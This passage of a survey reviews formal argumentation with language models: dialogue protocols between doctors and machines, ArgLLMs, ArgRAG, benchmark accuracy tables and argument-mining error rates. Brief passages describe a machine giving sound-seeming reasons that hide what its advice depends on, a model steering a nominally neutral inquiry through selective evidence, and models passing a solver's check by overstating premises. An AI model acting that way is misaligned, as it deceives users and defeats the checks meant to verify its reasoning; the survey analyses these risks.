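People and machines can also disagree about how much an argument matters. In *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, Rago, Li and Toni (2023) give each party a private QBAF, a graph in which every argument has a base score. The parties take turns adding attacks and supports to a public graph without scores. Each learns the other's arguments but chooses its own base scores for them. The conflict is resolved when both parties' evaluations of the topic are on the same side of 0.5.

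Their numerical example uses abstract arguments, which the drug case can fill in.

| Argument | Role | Machine's base score | Doctor's base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| give X | topic | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| X is contraindicated | attacks "give X" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| X worked last year | supports "give X" | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| a specialist made the entry | supports "X is contraindicated" | 0.6 | not known |
| the patient numbers differ | attacks "X is contraindicated" | not known | 0.6 |
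| the patient's diary records an improvement | supports "X worked last year" | not known | 0.5 |

Under DF-QuAD, "give X" has a final strength of 0.336 for the machine and 0.712 for the doctor. Both first state the argument for their side that links directly to the topic, and neither learns anything new. The machine then mentions the specialist. The doctor gives this argument a low base score of 0.2, so the doctor's strength for "give X" falls only to 0.648.

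The doctor now has two possible replies. If the doctor says that the patient numbers differ and the machine also scores this at 0.6, the machine's strength for "give X" rises to 0.42, and it still opposes the drug. If the doctor mentions the diary, the weaker argument at 0.5, the strength rises to 0.546, which ends the conflict. Rago and colleagues conclude that the strongest argument is not always the most effective.

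With these contents, the diary changes the machine's conclusion but does not correct its mistake. The exchange ends as soon as the two agree, so they never discuss the mix-up, and the false contraindication is still in the machine's graph the next time somebody prescribes X. A protocol that aims at agreement can therefore reward a doctor for working around an error instead of correcting it.

Rago and colleagues tested several strategies in simulations, with 1,000 runs for each configuration. When the machine gave up to four reasons at once and the simulated person said nothing, they resolved 13.9% of conflicts. With a person who replied, but was biased against the machine's arguments, the results depended mostly on how seriously the machine took those replies:

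| Base score the machine gives to the person's arguments | Conflicts resolved | Resolved conflicts in which the person came round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 79.3% |
| 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% |
| 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% |

Most of the additional agreement came from the machine changing its position. We can't say whether it should have, because the researchers generated the graphs at random and neither side was right or wrong.

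### Building an argument together

Suppose the machine can read the patient number on the contraindication entry, and the doctor can read the number on the patient's wristband. Neither can tell alone that the numbers differ, but in an inquiry they can construct that argument together. Elizabeth Black and Anthony Hunter designed a protocol for this that adds a public "question store" of premises the parties still have to prove. Here it would contain one question for the machine and one for the doctor.

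Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025), in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, extend inquiry to groups of medical experts, who can be people or programs. They derived 14 requirements from 14 medical articles about communication between specialists. Their protocol separates three requests that people often express with the same "why?": to explain a claim one accepts, to justify a claim one doubts, and to clarify a term.

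In their example, a psychologist describes a woman with fatigue, weight gain, dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease, and suggests depression. A general practitioner asks for a justification. An endocrinologist suggests an underactive thyroid instead, and justifies this with the dry skin and the family history. The psychologist had supplied both facts but didn't know the rule that connects them to the thyroid.

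The dialogue ends only when everyone consents. When the others want to finish, the psychologist refuses because nobody has responded to a proposal to test another hormone. They discuss the proposal, and the psychologist drops it. Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge that requiring so many explicit justifications makes discussions longer, but they found in a formative user study that the game met the experts' needs.

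Their rule about silence is riskier, because every statement that nobody has challenged by the end of the dialogue counts as agreed. In the example, the final agreement includes walking and a healthy diet, which the psychologist had recommended for the supposed depression. These are harmless, but a wrongly filed contraindication could enter the agreement in the same way. The rule relies on participants being assertive, yet half of the articles on which the requirements are based discuss individual constraints on communication, which Shaheen and colleagues say matter especially where there is a hierarchy. A junior doctor who is afraid to question a consultant, for example, would be recorded as agreeing.

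### Editing one argument instead of taking turns

A person and a machine can also work on the same argument graph. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model extracts arguments from documents and divides them into Toulmin's parts, including claims, the evidence for them, rebuttals, and "warrants", the often unstated rules that make the evidence relevant. The extracted graph stays fixed, and the analyst builds a working graph from it, where they can add, connect, question or delete anything. The model can only make proposals, which enter the working graph if the analyst accepts them.

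In one of the researchers' scenarios, an analyst asks whether a redesigned cancer immunotherapy helps patients when added to an existing treatment. The system finds 16 pieces of evidence in favour and four against. Colouring the evidence by source shows that 12 of the 16 supporting pieces come from studies in mice. None of the documents states the warrant that links results in mice to patients, so the system marks it as inferred. In the clinical trial, 27.7% of patients responded to the combination, compared with 36.0% on the existing treatment alone. The analyst therefore limits the claim to mice.

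An argument graph should make this sort of error easier to find, because every sentence in the mouse studies can be true while a connection between them is wrong. But the developers wrote the scenario themselves. In their study with outsiders, they gave four professionals guided demonstrations and didn't measure whether the system helped them find errors. A lawyer in the group pointed out that a supreme court ruling outweighs rulings from lower courts, which a count of supporting items would miss. A consultant worried about letting the system sort documents, because sorting them is how the consultant learns what they contain.

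GroundWork's division of power protects analysts from the model's mistakes better than from their own, because an analyst can leave out a sound rebuttal that the model proposes without giving a reason. In a critical discussion, the analyst would have to answer it.

### Should the machine try to persuade?

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues think researchers have focused too much on persuasion. They are concerned with value alignment, or ensuring that AI systems pursue their goals in ways that fit human values. They start from Stuart Russell's proposal that an AI system should remain uncertain about what people value and keep learning it by observing, asking and taking instruction. Sanjay Modgil argued in 2017 that a system to which people delegate decisions must then draw out their values as it works on the task.

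In one example, an assistant offers a user beach holidays in Dubai and Miami. The user prefers Miami and, when the assistant asks why, cites a report of unethical labour practices in Dubai. The assistant books Miami and can take the user's concern into account next time. An assistant trying to persuade the user to choose Dubai would have had little reason to ask why they preferred Miami.

Inquiry also permits moves that make no sense in persuasion, such as completing each other's arguments and attacking one's own. The machine can also point out inconsistencies in a person's reasoning. For example, if someone argues from the premise that all humans have a right to life but also supports the death penalty, the machine can show that these positions conflict. The person then decides how to resolve the conflict, perhaps by restricting the right to people who haven't killed anyone.

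The case for inquiry is good given the machine's aims, but persuasion gives each side a reason to look for flaws in the other's case, because each wants to win. Having two AI systems debate before a judge relies on the same idea. Inquiry tends to lose this advantage, since two cooperative parties may agree too quickly. The holiday assistant, for example, accepts the report about Dubai at once and doesn't ask whether similar objections apply to Miami. Floris Bex and colleagues combined inquiry and persuasion for criminal investigators, who look together for the best explanation of a case while each defends a preferred one.

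A machine can steer a dialogue even when the dialogue is called an inquiry. In one example, about abortion law, the program is supposed to explore the user's ethical reasoning without pushing a conclusion, and the user has asked for evidence on both sides. The studies it offers are about how a right to choose reduces poverty in developing countries. The user could ask for others, but only after noticing that something is missing.

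Disagreements about facts also differ from disagreements about values. The question of whose contraindication is in the file has a correct answer that an inquiry may reach. If two people rank rights differently, there may be nothing further to discover. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues accept that such conflicts often can't be resolved and suggest comparing the consequences of each option. But people who disagree about rights may also disagree about how much consequences should count.

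### What the rules take for granted

Rago and colleagues consider only truthful parties who agree on which arguments attack which. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues assume that the parties are honest and make every relevant move the protocol allows. They find this reasonable because inquiry is collaborative, but a collaborative purpose doesn't make the participants sincere. A commitment store can expose a machine that contradicts itself, but not one that consistently gives a medically sound reason when its advice really depends on the patient's ward. The duty to defend a claim is also a weak check on a language model, because the model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything.

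The rules also favour whoever is better at putting reasons into words. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse without being able to say how they can tell. If the machine asks why, the nurse has to retract the claim, even though it may be correct. Losing the argument should therefore not by itself decide the treatment. A protocol could let people register a doubt without giving a reason, which would then prompt another examination.

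Finally, a protocol can only bring together what the parties already know. Suppose a clerk copied this patient's number onto another patient's contraindication, so that the number on the entry matches the wristband. Even if the doctor and the machine are honest, answer every question and finish with consistent commitments, they will still agree to withhold a drug that the patient needs. A critical question such as "who recorded this, and about whom?" might make the doctor suspicious, but somebody would then have to leave the discussion and ask the patient.

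## Does formal argumentation make language models more accurate?

A dialogue protocol only combines what the parties already know, but a language model can add arguments on almost any subject in seconds. Several research groups have therefore used a language model to write and score the arguments, and a separate program to compute the verdict by fixed rules. One hope was that this would also make the answers more accurate, since each would be based on arguments for and against.

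Formal argumentation has mostly not made language models more accurate so far. Capable models tend to give more correct answers when asked directly than when used with general-purpose argumentation methods. In a broad comparison from November 2026, the methods that beat direct answers were built for one kind of task, and they outscored the same model with the same material by at most about four percentage points.

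### Four stages

Han and colleagues, who ran that comparison, divide the work of such systems into four stages:

- Construction: the system collects arguments and determines which attack or support which. The arguments can come from the language model's own knowledge, a debate, retrieved documents or, as in the glioblastoma system, clinical guidelines.
- Assessment: each argument gets a base score, or the system establishes preferences between arguments. Some systems also give each attack and support a weight.
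- Formal reasoning: a program applies a semantics, such as DF-QuAD or the grounded semantics.
- Decision: a fixed rule, usually a threshold of 0.5, turns the result into an answer, or a language model reads the result and answers.

When a fixed rule derives the verdict from the graph, the graph can explain the verdict. In LLM-ASPIC+ (2025), a language model extracts rules and preferences from a text, and a program computes the grounded extension, which is the set of accepted arguments. But a language model then gives the answer, with the extension as guidance. It can depart from the extension, so a doctor who reads the accepted arguments can't be sure the answer depended on them.

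### One claim, step by step

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known design, ArgLLMs. One of its examples is the claim that drinking milk is a good idea when you have a cough. The scores below are invented to show the calculation.

1. The language model writes one argument for the claim (milk is a traditional remedy) and one against it (no scientific studies have confirmed that it helps).
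2. The model rates each argument. Suppose it gives 0.4 to the argument for milk and 0.6 to the argument against.
3. A program applies DF-QuAD. If the claim starts at 0.5, then g = (1 − 0.6) − (1 − 0.4) = −0.2, and the claim's final strength is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. This is not above 0.5, so the system labels the claim false.

A deeper version adds a supporter and an attacker to each of the two arguments. Suppose the traditional-remedy argument gets an attacker at 0.8 and a supporter at 0.3, which together lower it from 0.4 to 0.2. The argument about missing studies gets an attacker at 0.7 and a supporter at 0.5, which together lower it from 0.6 to 0.48. The claim then ends at 0.36.

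With one argument on each side and a neutral base score, the semantics adds little, because the higher-scoring argument always decides the verdict. Freedman and colleagues also tested a version in which the model estimates the claim's base score. If the model gives the milk claim a score of 0.7, the shallow graph produces 0.7 − 0.14 = 0.56, and the verdict changes to true. A claim that starts at 0.8 is still judged true unless the attacker outscores the supporter by at least 0.375.

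Freedman and colleagues used 500 claims from each of three datasets, which cover common misconceptions, general knowledge that takes several steps of reasoning, and medical exam questions. Half the claims were true. They tested seven main models on all three datasets and the larger GPT-4o on only the medical claims. The seven main models are all well behind today's best. The middle column averages results over the 21 combinations of main model and dataset.

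| Method | Average accuracy | GPT-4o, medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 66.4% | 85% |
| Model's confidence in the claim, no arguments | 65.7% | 82% |
| Chain of thought | 68.1% | 85% |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5, one level | 60.4% | 74% |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5, two levels | 61.6% | 76% |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at the model's estimate, one level | 66.0% | 83% |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at the model's estimate, two levels | 65.4% | 80% |

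Freedman and colleagues call the accuracy comparable to that of the other methods. This is fair for the versions that start from the model's estimate of the claim, but the neutral versions are clearly less accurate. The estimate alone is right 65.7% of the time, so adding arguments to it changes accuracy very little on average. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the estimate, which enters the graph as a number with no reason given for it.

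### Arguments from documents and from several models

An ArgLLM's arguments can be false, because the model writes them from memory. Retrieval-augmented generation addresses a similar problem in ordinary question answering by having a search program find relevant passages, which the language model reads before it answers. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) turns these passages into arguments. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant, and the system drops the irrelevant ones. The model then identifies which of the remaining passages support or contradict each other. Every argument starts with a strength of 0.5, and a program computes the claim's final strength with the quadratic energy semantics.

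The links between passages run in both directions, so passages that agree strengthen each other. If two passages support a claim but are not linked to each other, the claim rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If they also support each other, each passage rises to about 0.65 and the claim to about 0.81. This extra increase makes sense when the passages report independent studies, but it is the same when they repeat a single rumour.

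Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on health claims, using passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and on claims by US presidential candidates, using passages from Reddit. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini, with ten passages for the methods that use retrieval.

| Method | Health claims | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, no passages | 83.8% | 72.5% |
| Plain retrieval | 67.0% | 71.6% |
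| ArgRAG | 89.8% | 80.4% |

These gains are large, but the passages were so poor that plain retrieval did worse than no retrieval. When the model labels every passage irrelevant, ArgRAG asks it about the claim directly, without any passages. Some of the gain may therefore come from ignoring bad passages rather than from the semantics. The links between passages did help, especially on the political claims. Replacing the uniform base scores with the search program's scores lowered accuracy, presumably because a passage can closely resemble a claim and still be unreliable.

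Another way to reduce mistakes is to use several models. They often debate freely, which makes it hard to tell which statements justified the answer. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the evidence from each model a formal structure. Vasileiou and colleagues describe the aim as limiting the damage from any single model's fabrications. This should work best if the models make different mistakes. If they all learned the same false belief about milk, combining their arguments won't remove it.

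### Better base scores

A language model's score for an argument is a sometimes poor estimate of its own uncertainty. A model may rate an argument at 0.7 and a paraphrase of it at 0.6, or use the scale differently for different subjects. In their public web system, Dejl and colleagues ask the model for scores directly, and they name other methods as future work. Freedman and colleagues suggest sampling several answers, reading the model's internal probabilities, or grouping sampled arguments that mean the same thing. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) evaluated methods of this kind within ArgLLMs, and Han and colleagues built on their code.

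*ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares arguments in pairs, because it is easier to say which of two arguments is stronger than to put a number on one. A language model acts as judge and compares every argument supporting a claim with every argument attacking it. The system then fits the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors, to the results. This gives each argument a strength θ, and the probability that argument a beats argument b is θₐ / (θₐ + θ_b). An argument with θ = 0.6 should therefore beat one with θ = 0.2 in three comparisons out of four. The system averages each argument's θ with the judge's original score and uses the result in a DF-QuAD-style calculation.

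The comparisons improved on ArgLLM in most cases. With the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, they raised accuracy from 67.7% to 69.0% on the medical claims, from 68.4% to 75.8% on general knowledge and from 68.4% to 79.4% on misconceptions. But the better of direct questioning and chain of thought was more accurate on all three, at 76.0%, 82.4% and 83.6%.

When the 70B model judged smaller models' arguments, the resulting answers were often more accurate than the smaller models' direct answers, but never as accurate as the 70B model's direct answers. When the four smaller models judged their own arguments, the method averaged 59.4% accuracy, compared with 59.2% for direct questions and 62.4% for chain of thought. The method also needs many more calls to the language model.

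Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, train a model to give scores that lead to correct verdicts. The scorer takes a claim, an argument and whether the argument supports or attacks the claim, and outputs a base score. A program then uses DF-QuAD to compute the claim's strength, starting from a neutral value. During training, the target strength is 1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one and 0.5 for an uncertain one. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each base score would alter the claim's strength, and adjusts the scorer to bring the strength closer to the target. The researchers separately train the model that writes the arguments, rewarding arguments that lead to the right verdict.

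They tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 750 claims from existing datasets and on 1,746 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. Each claim was true, false or uncertain. The AVeriTeC column averages accuracy across the three classes, so always giving the same answer would score 33.3%.

| Method | 750 claims | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% |
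| Direct answer, trained on labelled examples | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Direct answer, trained by reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Arguments, every base score 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
| Arguments, model asked for base scores | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Trained writer, model asked for base scores | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| Untrained writer, trained scorer | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Trained writer and trained scorer | 66.8% | 45.8% |

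Training the scorer helped much more than training the writer, so bad scores were probably a bigger problem here than bad arguments. On the 750 claims, the trained scorer's lead over the best direct method was within the margin of error, and on AVeriTeC it did worse than the best direct method. With a second model, Gemma, the best trained scorer on each dataset did better than the untrained argumentation methods, but some of the other trained scorers did not. All the trained scorers were less accurate than direct answers with Gemma.

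The scorer that did best on the 750 claims was worse at ranking arguments by quality than simply asking the model, with a rank correlation of 0.71 with the expected order, compared with 0.88. However, GPT-5 wrote the arguments for this test, and the expected order is also synthetic. Training the scorer to respect this order as well raised the correlation to 0.92 but lowered accuracy on the 750 claims to 58.4%. With quadratic energy instead of DF-QuAD, the same training gave 68.0% accuracy, so the trade-off may be avoidable.

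One possible reason for the weaker ranking is that the scorer also reads the claim, so it could learn to judge the claim itself and then give high scores to the arguments that support its judgement. The verdicts would improve, but a doctor could no longer read the scores as assessments of the arguments.

### The November 2026 comparison: debates

Han and colleagues tested ArgLLM and their own method, Qnt-Arg, on 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six datasets. The questions were about whether a reply changed someone's mind in an online discussion, who won debates in three collections, whether the petitioner won before the Supreme Court, and what Wikipedia editors decided about articles proposed for deletion. They removed announcements of the outcomes from the transcripts.

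In Qnt-Arg, a language model writes an argument from the perspective of each selected speaker in the debate. In the two-level version, it then writes one supporting and one attacking argument per speaker, each aimed at one of the first-level arguments. The claim's starting value is the probability given by a "decision model", which scores fixed answer options instead of generating text.

| Method | Accuracy |
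|---|---|
| Direct question | 74.38% |
| Chain of thought | 75.62% |
| Majority of five answers | 76.44% |
| Decision model alone | 76.99% |
| ArgLLM, one level | 65.69% |
| ArgLLM, two levels | 64.64% |
| Qnt-Arg, one level | 78.32% |
| Qnt-Arg, two levels | 78.41% |

ArgLLM had two disadvantages. Freedman and colleagues designed it to check facts, whereas many of these questions are about who persuaded an audience. Han and colleagues also started its claims at 0.5, which in the original tests scored about four to six points lower than starting from the model's own estimates. Using those estimates would probably have helped, but a gain of four to six points would not close a gap of nine or ten.

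Qnt-Arg answered 31 more of the 2,186 questions correctly than the decision model alone. On the Supreme Court cases, taking the majority of five answers was more accurate than Qnt-Arg, at 83.6% to 81.0%. The text-writing model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ran with its "thinking" mode off, so direct answers with that mode on might have been more accurate.

### The November 2026 comparison: retrieved evidence

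For fact-checking, Han and colleagues used AVeriTeC and two other datasets, CONFACT and DeepFact-Bench. They compared ArgRAG with a second method of their own, Qlt-Arg, which treats each retrieved item as an argument. If two items contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one, and if they are equally credible, neither attacks. A program computes the grounded extension. A language model then answers after reading all the items, their credibility scores and a list of the accepted ones. These are the results with ten retrieved items:

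| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, no evidence | 78.56% | 68.00% | 84.00% |
| Plain retrieval | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |
| Plain retrieval, decision model | 76.27% | 80.00% | 86.00% |
| ArgRAG | 68.69% | 62.31% | 79.50% |
| ArgRAG with model-estimated base scores | 69.02% | 65.83% | 80.50% |
| ArgRAG with relation weights | 69.18% | 68.84% | 81.00% |
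| Qlt-Arg on every question | 80.33% | 77.89% | 82.00% |
| Qlt-Arg only where the grounded extension excludes an item | 78.40% | 80.50% | 84.00% |

On AVeriTeC, ArgRAG with ten items of evidence was less accurate than the same language model with none. Its accuracy fell from 63.50% with five items to 62.31% with ten, while that of plain retrieval rose from 76.50% to 78.00%. One likely cause is that ArgRAG labels each item's relation to the claim separately. If one item gives the date a law took effect and another gives the date a politician left office, neither alone may show whether the politician was in office under that law, but a model that reads both together can work it out.

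This result conflicts with the results of ArgRAG's original tests, but those tests used different datasets and models. ArgRAG may help most when, as in the original tests, the retrieved passages are misleading and the model is easily misled by them.

Qlt-Arg has a different weakness, which is that its grounded extension usually kept all ten items (in 73.11% of the questions in CONFACT, 81.91% in AVeriTeC and 93.50% in DeepFact-Bench). In those cases the language model received a list with every item marked as accepted, so the formal step did not distinguish between them. Another classical semantics wouldn't help. Attacks only run from higher to lower credibility, so the graph has no cycles, and all four classical semantics give the same result on graphs without cycles.

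The formal step can help when the evidence conflicts. One question was whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news headline reported this, but the article under it attributed the tear to vomiting. The decision model gave the article 0.62 for credibility and the headline 0.40, so the article attacked the headline. The language model answered "yes" with plain retrieval, but correctly answered "no" when given the scores and the list of accepted items.

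Han and colleagues therefore tried using Qlt-Arg only for questions where the grounded extension excludes something, and plain retrieval for the rest. This combination beat plain retrieval alone with the same model on all three datasets, with both five and ten items, by 0.17 to 3.08 points.

### Which parts of the method did the work?

Han and colleagues also removed parts of Qnt-Arg one at a time. In the full method, the language model scores an argument's validity separately from how well it supports or attacks its target. For example, "milk contains calcium" is true but hardly a reason to drink milk for a cough. A single score would combine these two judgements.

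| Claim's starting score | Scores for arguments and relations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| decision model's probability | separate | 78.41% |
| 0.5 | separate | 74.75% |
| decision model's probability | one joint score | 76.72% |
| 0.5 | one joint score | 72.37% |

The starting score, or prior, matters most. With a neutral prior, the full set of arguments gives 74.75% accuracy, barely more than the 74.38% from asking the language model directly. With the decision model's prior but only joint scores, Qnt-Arg is slightly less accurate than the decision model alone. When the language model supplies the prior, accuracy is 75.30%. The arguments added about 0.9 points to the language model's accuracy and 1.4 to the decision model's.

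The best evidence for the formal calculation comes from a test in which a language model received the same graph, scores, weights and prior as the program and gave the verdict itself. The model was right 75.07% of the time, and 73.92% when it saw only the text of the arguments, while the program was right 78.41% of the time. The model would have done better by copying the prior, which was right 76.99% of the time. Calculating the strengths therefore gives more accurate verdicts than showing the graph to a model, at least for debates.

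In fact-checking, where a language model makes the final decision, the list of accepted items improved accuracy only when combined with the credibility scores. On CONFACT, accuracy was 78.23% with neither, 78.52% with the scores alone, 76.72% with the list alone and 80.33% with both.

Qnt-Arg helped most when the decision model's confidence was low. In one debate about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the decision model gave the side in favour a 0.385 probability of winning. The graph raised this to 0.526, which made the prediction correct. Without two rebuttals aimed at opposing speakers, the probability would have been 0.492 and the prediction would have stayed wrong. But when the decision model's confidence was 0.8 or higher, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. More than half of the questions fell in this group, so a designer could save work and avoid some errors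 by building a graph only for the others.

### How much accuracy could corrections win back?

Defenders of these systems can reply that accuracy was never the main aim. Freedman and colleagues argued in 2025 that accuracy can't measure the most important features of ArgLLMs, such as explanations that determine the verdict and that a person can contest. Vasileiou and colleagues want researchers to measure whether people and machines together decide better than either does alone. On this view, more mistakes from an argumentation system are acceptable if people can find and correct them by editing the graph.

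Suppose the argumentation system is right in a share p of cases and a direct answer is right in a share q. A reviewer inspects every graph, corrects a share f of the system's wrong verdicts and wrongly changes a share b of its right ones. The reviewed system is more accurate than the unreviewed direct answer if the net gain from review, (1 − p)·f − p·b, is greater than the initial gap in accuracy, q − p.

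| Comparison | p | q | Errors to correct if the reviewer spoils nothing | Errors to correct if the reviewer spoils 5% of right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM with estimated start, GPT-4o, medical claims | 83% | 85% | 12% | 36% |
| ArgLLM, one level, debates | 65.69% | 74.38% | 25% | 35% |
| ArgRAG, ten items, AVeriTeC | 62.31% | 78.00% | 42% | 50% |

These are minimum figures, because a reviewer would also catch some errors in direct answers, particularly if the model gives its reasons in prose. The graph has to make errors easier to find than prose does, by enough to offset the loss in accuracy. Both papers by Freedman and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. Vasileiou and colleagues likewise say it is an open question whether inspecting arguments saves time and how easily people can find and correct mistakes.

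A two-point loss in accuracy seems acceptable for a decision that someone will review, such as whether to prescribe a drug, if the reviewer knows the subject and rarely overturns a correct verdict. A 16-point loss is hard to justify without evidence that reviewers find nearly half of the errors. If a system checks thousands of claims a day and nobody reads the graphs, being able to correct them doesn't justify any loss.

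A hospital can, however, use both methods by getting a direct answer from the model, building the graph as well, and having a doctor look closely whenever the two results differ. The graph still wouldn't explain the direct answer, because the model didn't use the graph to produce it.

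## How well do language models build and evaluate arguments?

A hospital that relies on an argument graph needs to know whether the graph matches the patient's file. The program that computes the verdict, often called a solver, applies its rules exactly, but only to the graph it receives. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues note in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) that the solver's guarantees depend on accurate and complete arguments. Han and colleagues likewise found that the benefits of argumentation vary with how a system constructs arguments and relations.

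Language models now do much of the work of building arguments. The models tested so far did well on short, tidy arguments and much worse on conversations, where they missed most of the connections. Most were also unreliable at working out what follows from a finished set of arguments, a task that a solver can do exactly.

### One wrong attack

In the drug example, the contraindication (b) attacks the case for prescribing (a), and the claim that the entry belongs to another patient (c) attacks b. Suppose a language model finds all three arguments but gets one attack wrong. The last column assumes base scores of 0.5.

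| Mistake in the graph | Accepted under grounded semantics | Advice | Strength of a under DF-QuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | a, c | give X | 0.375 |
| c's attack on b is missing | b, c | withhold X | 0.25 |
| c's attack on b is reversed | b | withhold X | 0.25 |
| b's attack on a is missing | a, c | give X | 0.5 |
| b's attack on a is reversed | a, c | give X | 0.5 |

A mistake about c's attack makes the solver withhold a drug that the patient needs. A mistake about b's attack is harder to notice because it leaves the advice unchanged. But if a nurse then proves that the entry does belong to this patient, the solver should switch to withholding X, as it would with the correct graph. With either faulty graph, it would still recommend X, because nothing attacks a.

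### From text to graph

Argument mining is the automatic translation of text into arguments and their relations. Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla (2026), in *Designing and Analysing Argument Mining Pipelines*, distinguish systems that produce the whole graph in one step from systems that work through a series of tasks. The main tasks are:

- segmentation: finding the stretches of text, or units, that belong to an argument
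- classification: labelling each unit, for example as a claim or a premise
- linking: deciding which units bear on which others
- typing: deciding whether each link is a support or an attack

Researchers usually report precision, the share of a system's findings that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct answers that it finds. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low.

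In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini to draw graphs of 42 textbook arguments averaging about 330 characters. Two annotators gave the graphs 2.96 out of 3 for completeness (including all the major claims and premises) and 2.92 for faithfulness (adding nothing the text didn't support). The system identified 92.5% of the main conclusions correctly, but only 80.6% of the links were correct when an annotator compared them with the textbook's diagrams. This comparison left out cases where the two graphs had fewer than two units in common.

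So a graph can look complete and faithful but contain a wrong link. If each link independently had an 80.6% chance of being correct, both attacks in the drug example would be correct 65% of the time, and all the links in a ten-link graph only 12% of the time. Real errors probably cluster in difficult texts, which would make error-free graphs more common than these figures.

Argument structure is much harder to predict in conversations. In *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters and some smaller trained ones. On the BBC debate programme *Question Time*, the configuration with the highest precision for relations had 44% precision and 22% recall. On conversations between people solving a mystery together, the same configuration had 27% precision and 8% recall.

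The models had the most difficulty identifying which units were related. When they paired the right units, they almost always recognised a support and usually recognised an attack. But they reported few relations, and in the longer discussions they mostly connected neighbouring units. In one Reddit exchange, only later turns make it clear that "You are wrong" attacks "he's killing it".

Larger models would presumably do better, but missed links are a particular concern in a hospital, where the contraindication could be on one page of a file and the mismatched patient number twenty pages later. As with a missing argument, the doctor would see no sign on the screen that an attack is missing.

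### How errors build up

When a system works in stages, a mistake in an early stage causes mistakes in later ones. If it merges the contraindication and the mismatch into one unit, it can't record that one attacks the other. Pirozelli and colleagues measured this effect by running a simplified version of their system twice on two public datasets, once from the raw text and once with the correct units supplied. The table gives the F1 score for links, out of 100.

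| Texts | From raw text | Correct units supplied | Earlier system trained for the task, from raw text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of medical trials | 20.8 | 51.5 | 39.7 |
| Student essays | 0.4 | 22.9 | 55.7 |

The score of 0.4 exaggerates the problem. A unit counted as correct only if its boundaries matched the annotators' exactly, so one extra word could make a sensible link count as an error. Still, most links in the essays were wrong even when the units were correct, probably in part because the essays are much longer than the abstracts.

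Systems that use numerical strengths also need someone to judge how good each argument is. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models, all well behind today's best, on 46 tasks from 33 datasets. GPT-4.1 did best, with an average F1 of 0.597 out of 1 on argument mining but only 0.477 on judging argument quality. Using a larger model helped little with quality. People disagree about what makes an argument good, so some of these errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. But a base score is a judgement of this sort, and a solver treats it as given.

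A model's line of reasoning can be acceptable even if it doesn't match an expert's. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) studied 84 false health claims that misrepresented real studies. GPT-5 turned the experts' and the models' explanations into graphs, which the researchers split into separate lines of reasoning. Only 19.0% of GPT-5's lines of reasoning matched an expert's, but 81.6% either matched or were judged to be grounded in the study, relevant and sufficient to reject the claim. The 81.6% figure may be somewhat high, because GPT-5 was one of the three models that judged relevance and sufficiency.

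### When a solver approves the wrong argument

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, AAR, in which a language model rewrites an argument as premises and a conclusion. A solver tests whether the premises entail the conclusion, and a language model judges whether the reconstruction matches the original text. If either check fails, the first model tries again.

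Every argument that AAR produced was valid. But when a language model judge compared these arguments with those from Ryu and colleagues' improved system, it found AAR's more faithful to the text in only 21.4% of cases, excluding ties. GPT-5.2 without a solver produced valid arguments 80.8% of the time, but the judge found its arguments more faithful in 48.8% of the comparisons. People who checked the judge's decisions found 89.5% of them correct.

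AAR often turned arguments that only made a conclusion likely into deductions. A model can pass the solver's check by overstating a premise, for example by turning "this medicine reduces cold symptoms" into a claim about all medicines. In the hospital, a model could do the same by changing "patients with Y usually get X" to "patients with Y always get X". The argument would then be valid, but in ASPIC+ the rule would be strict, so no one could attack that step.

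The model also has to supply premises that the text leaves out. In the 3,175 arguments that Ryu and colleagues collected, 41% of the reconstructed premises were implicit on average. A doctor can't check implicit premises by looking for them in the file.

### Can a second model check the graph?

In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) took graphs of 112 short texts that people had annotated and planted one defect at a time, such as a missing field, a reference to a non-existent node or claims that support each other in a circle. They then asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to review the graphs. The model found at least 96% of the defects of each type in at least one of three attempts.

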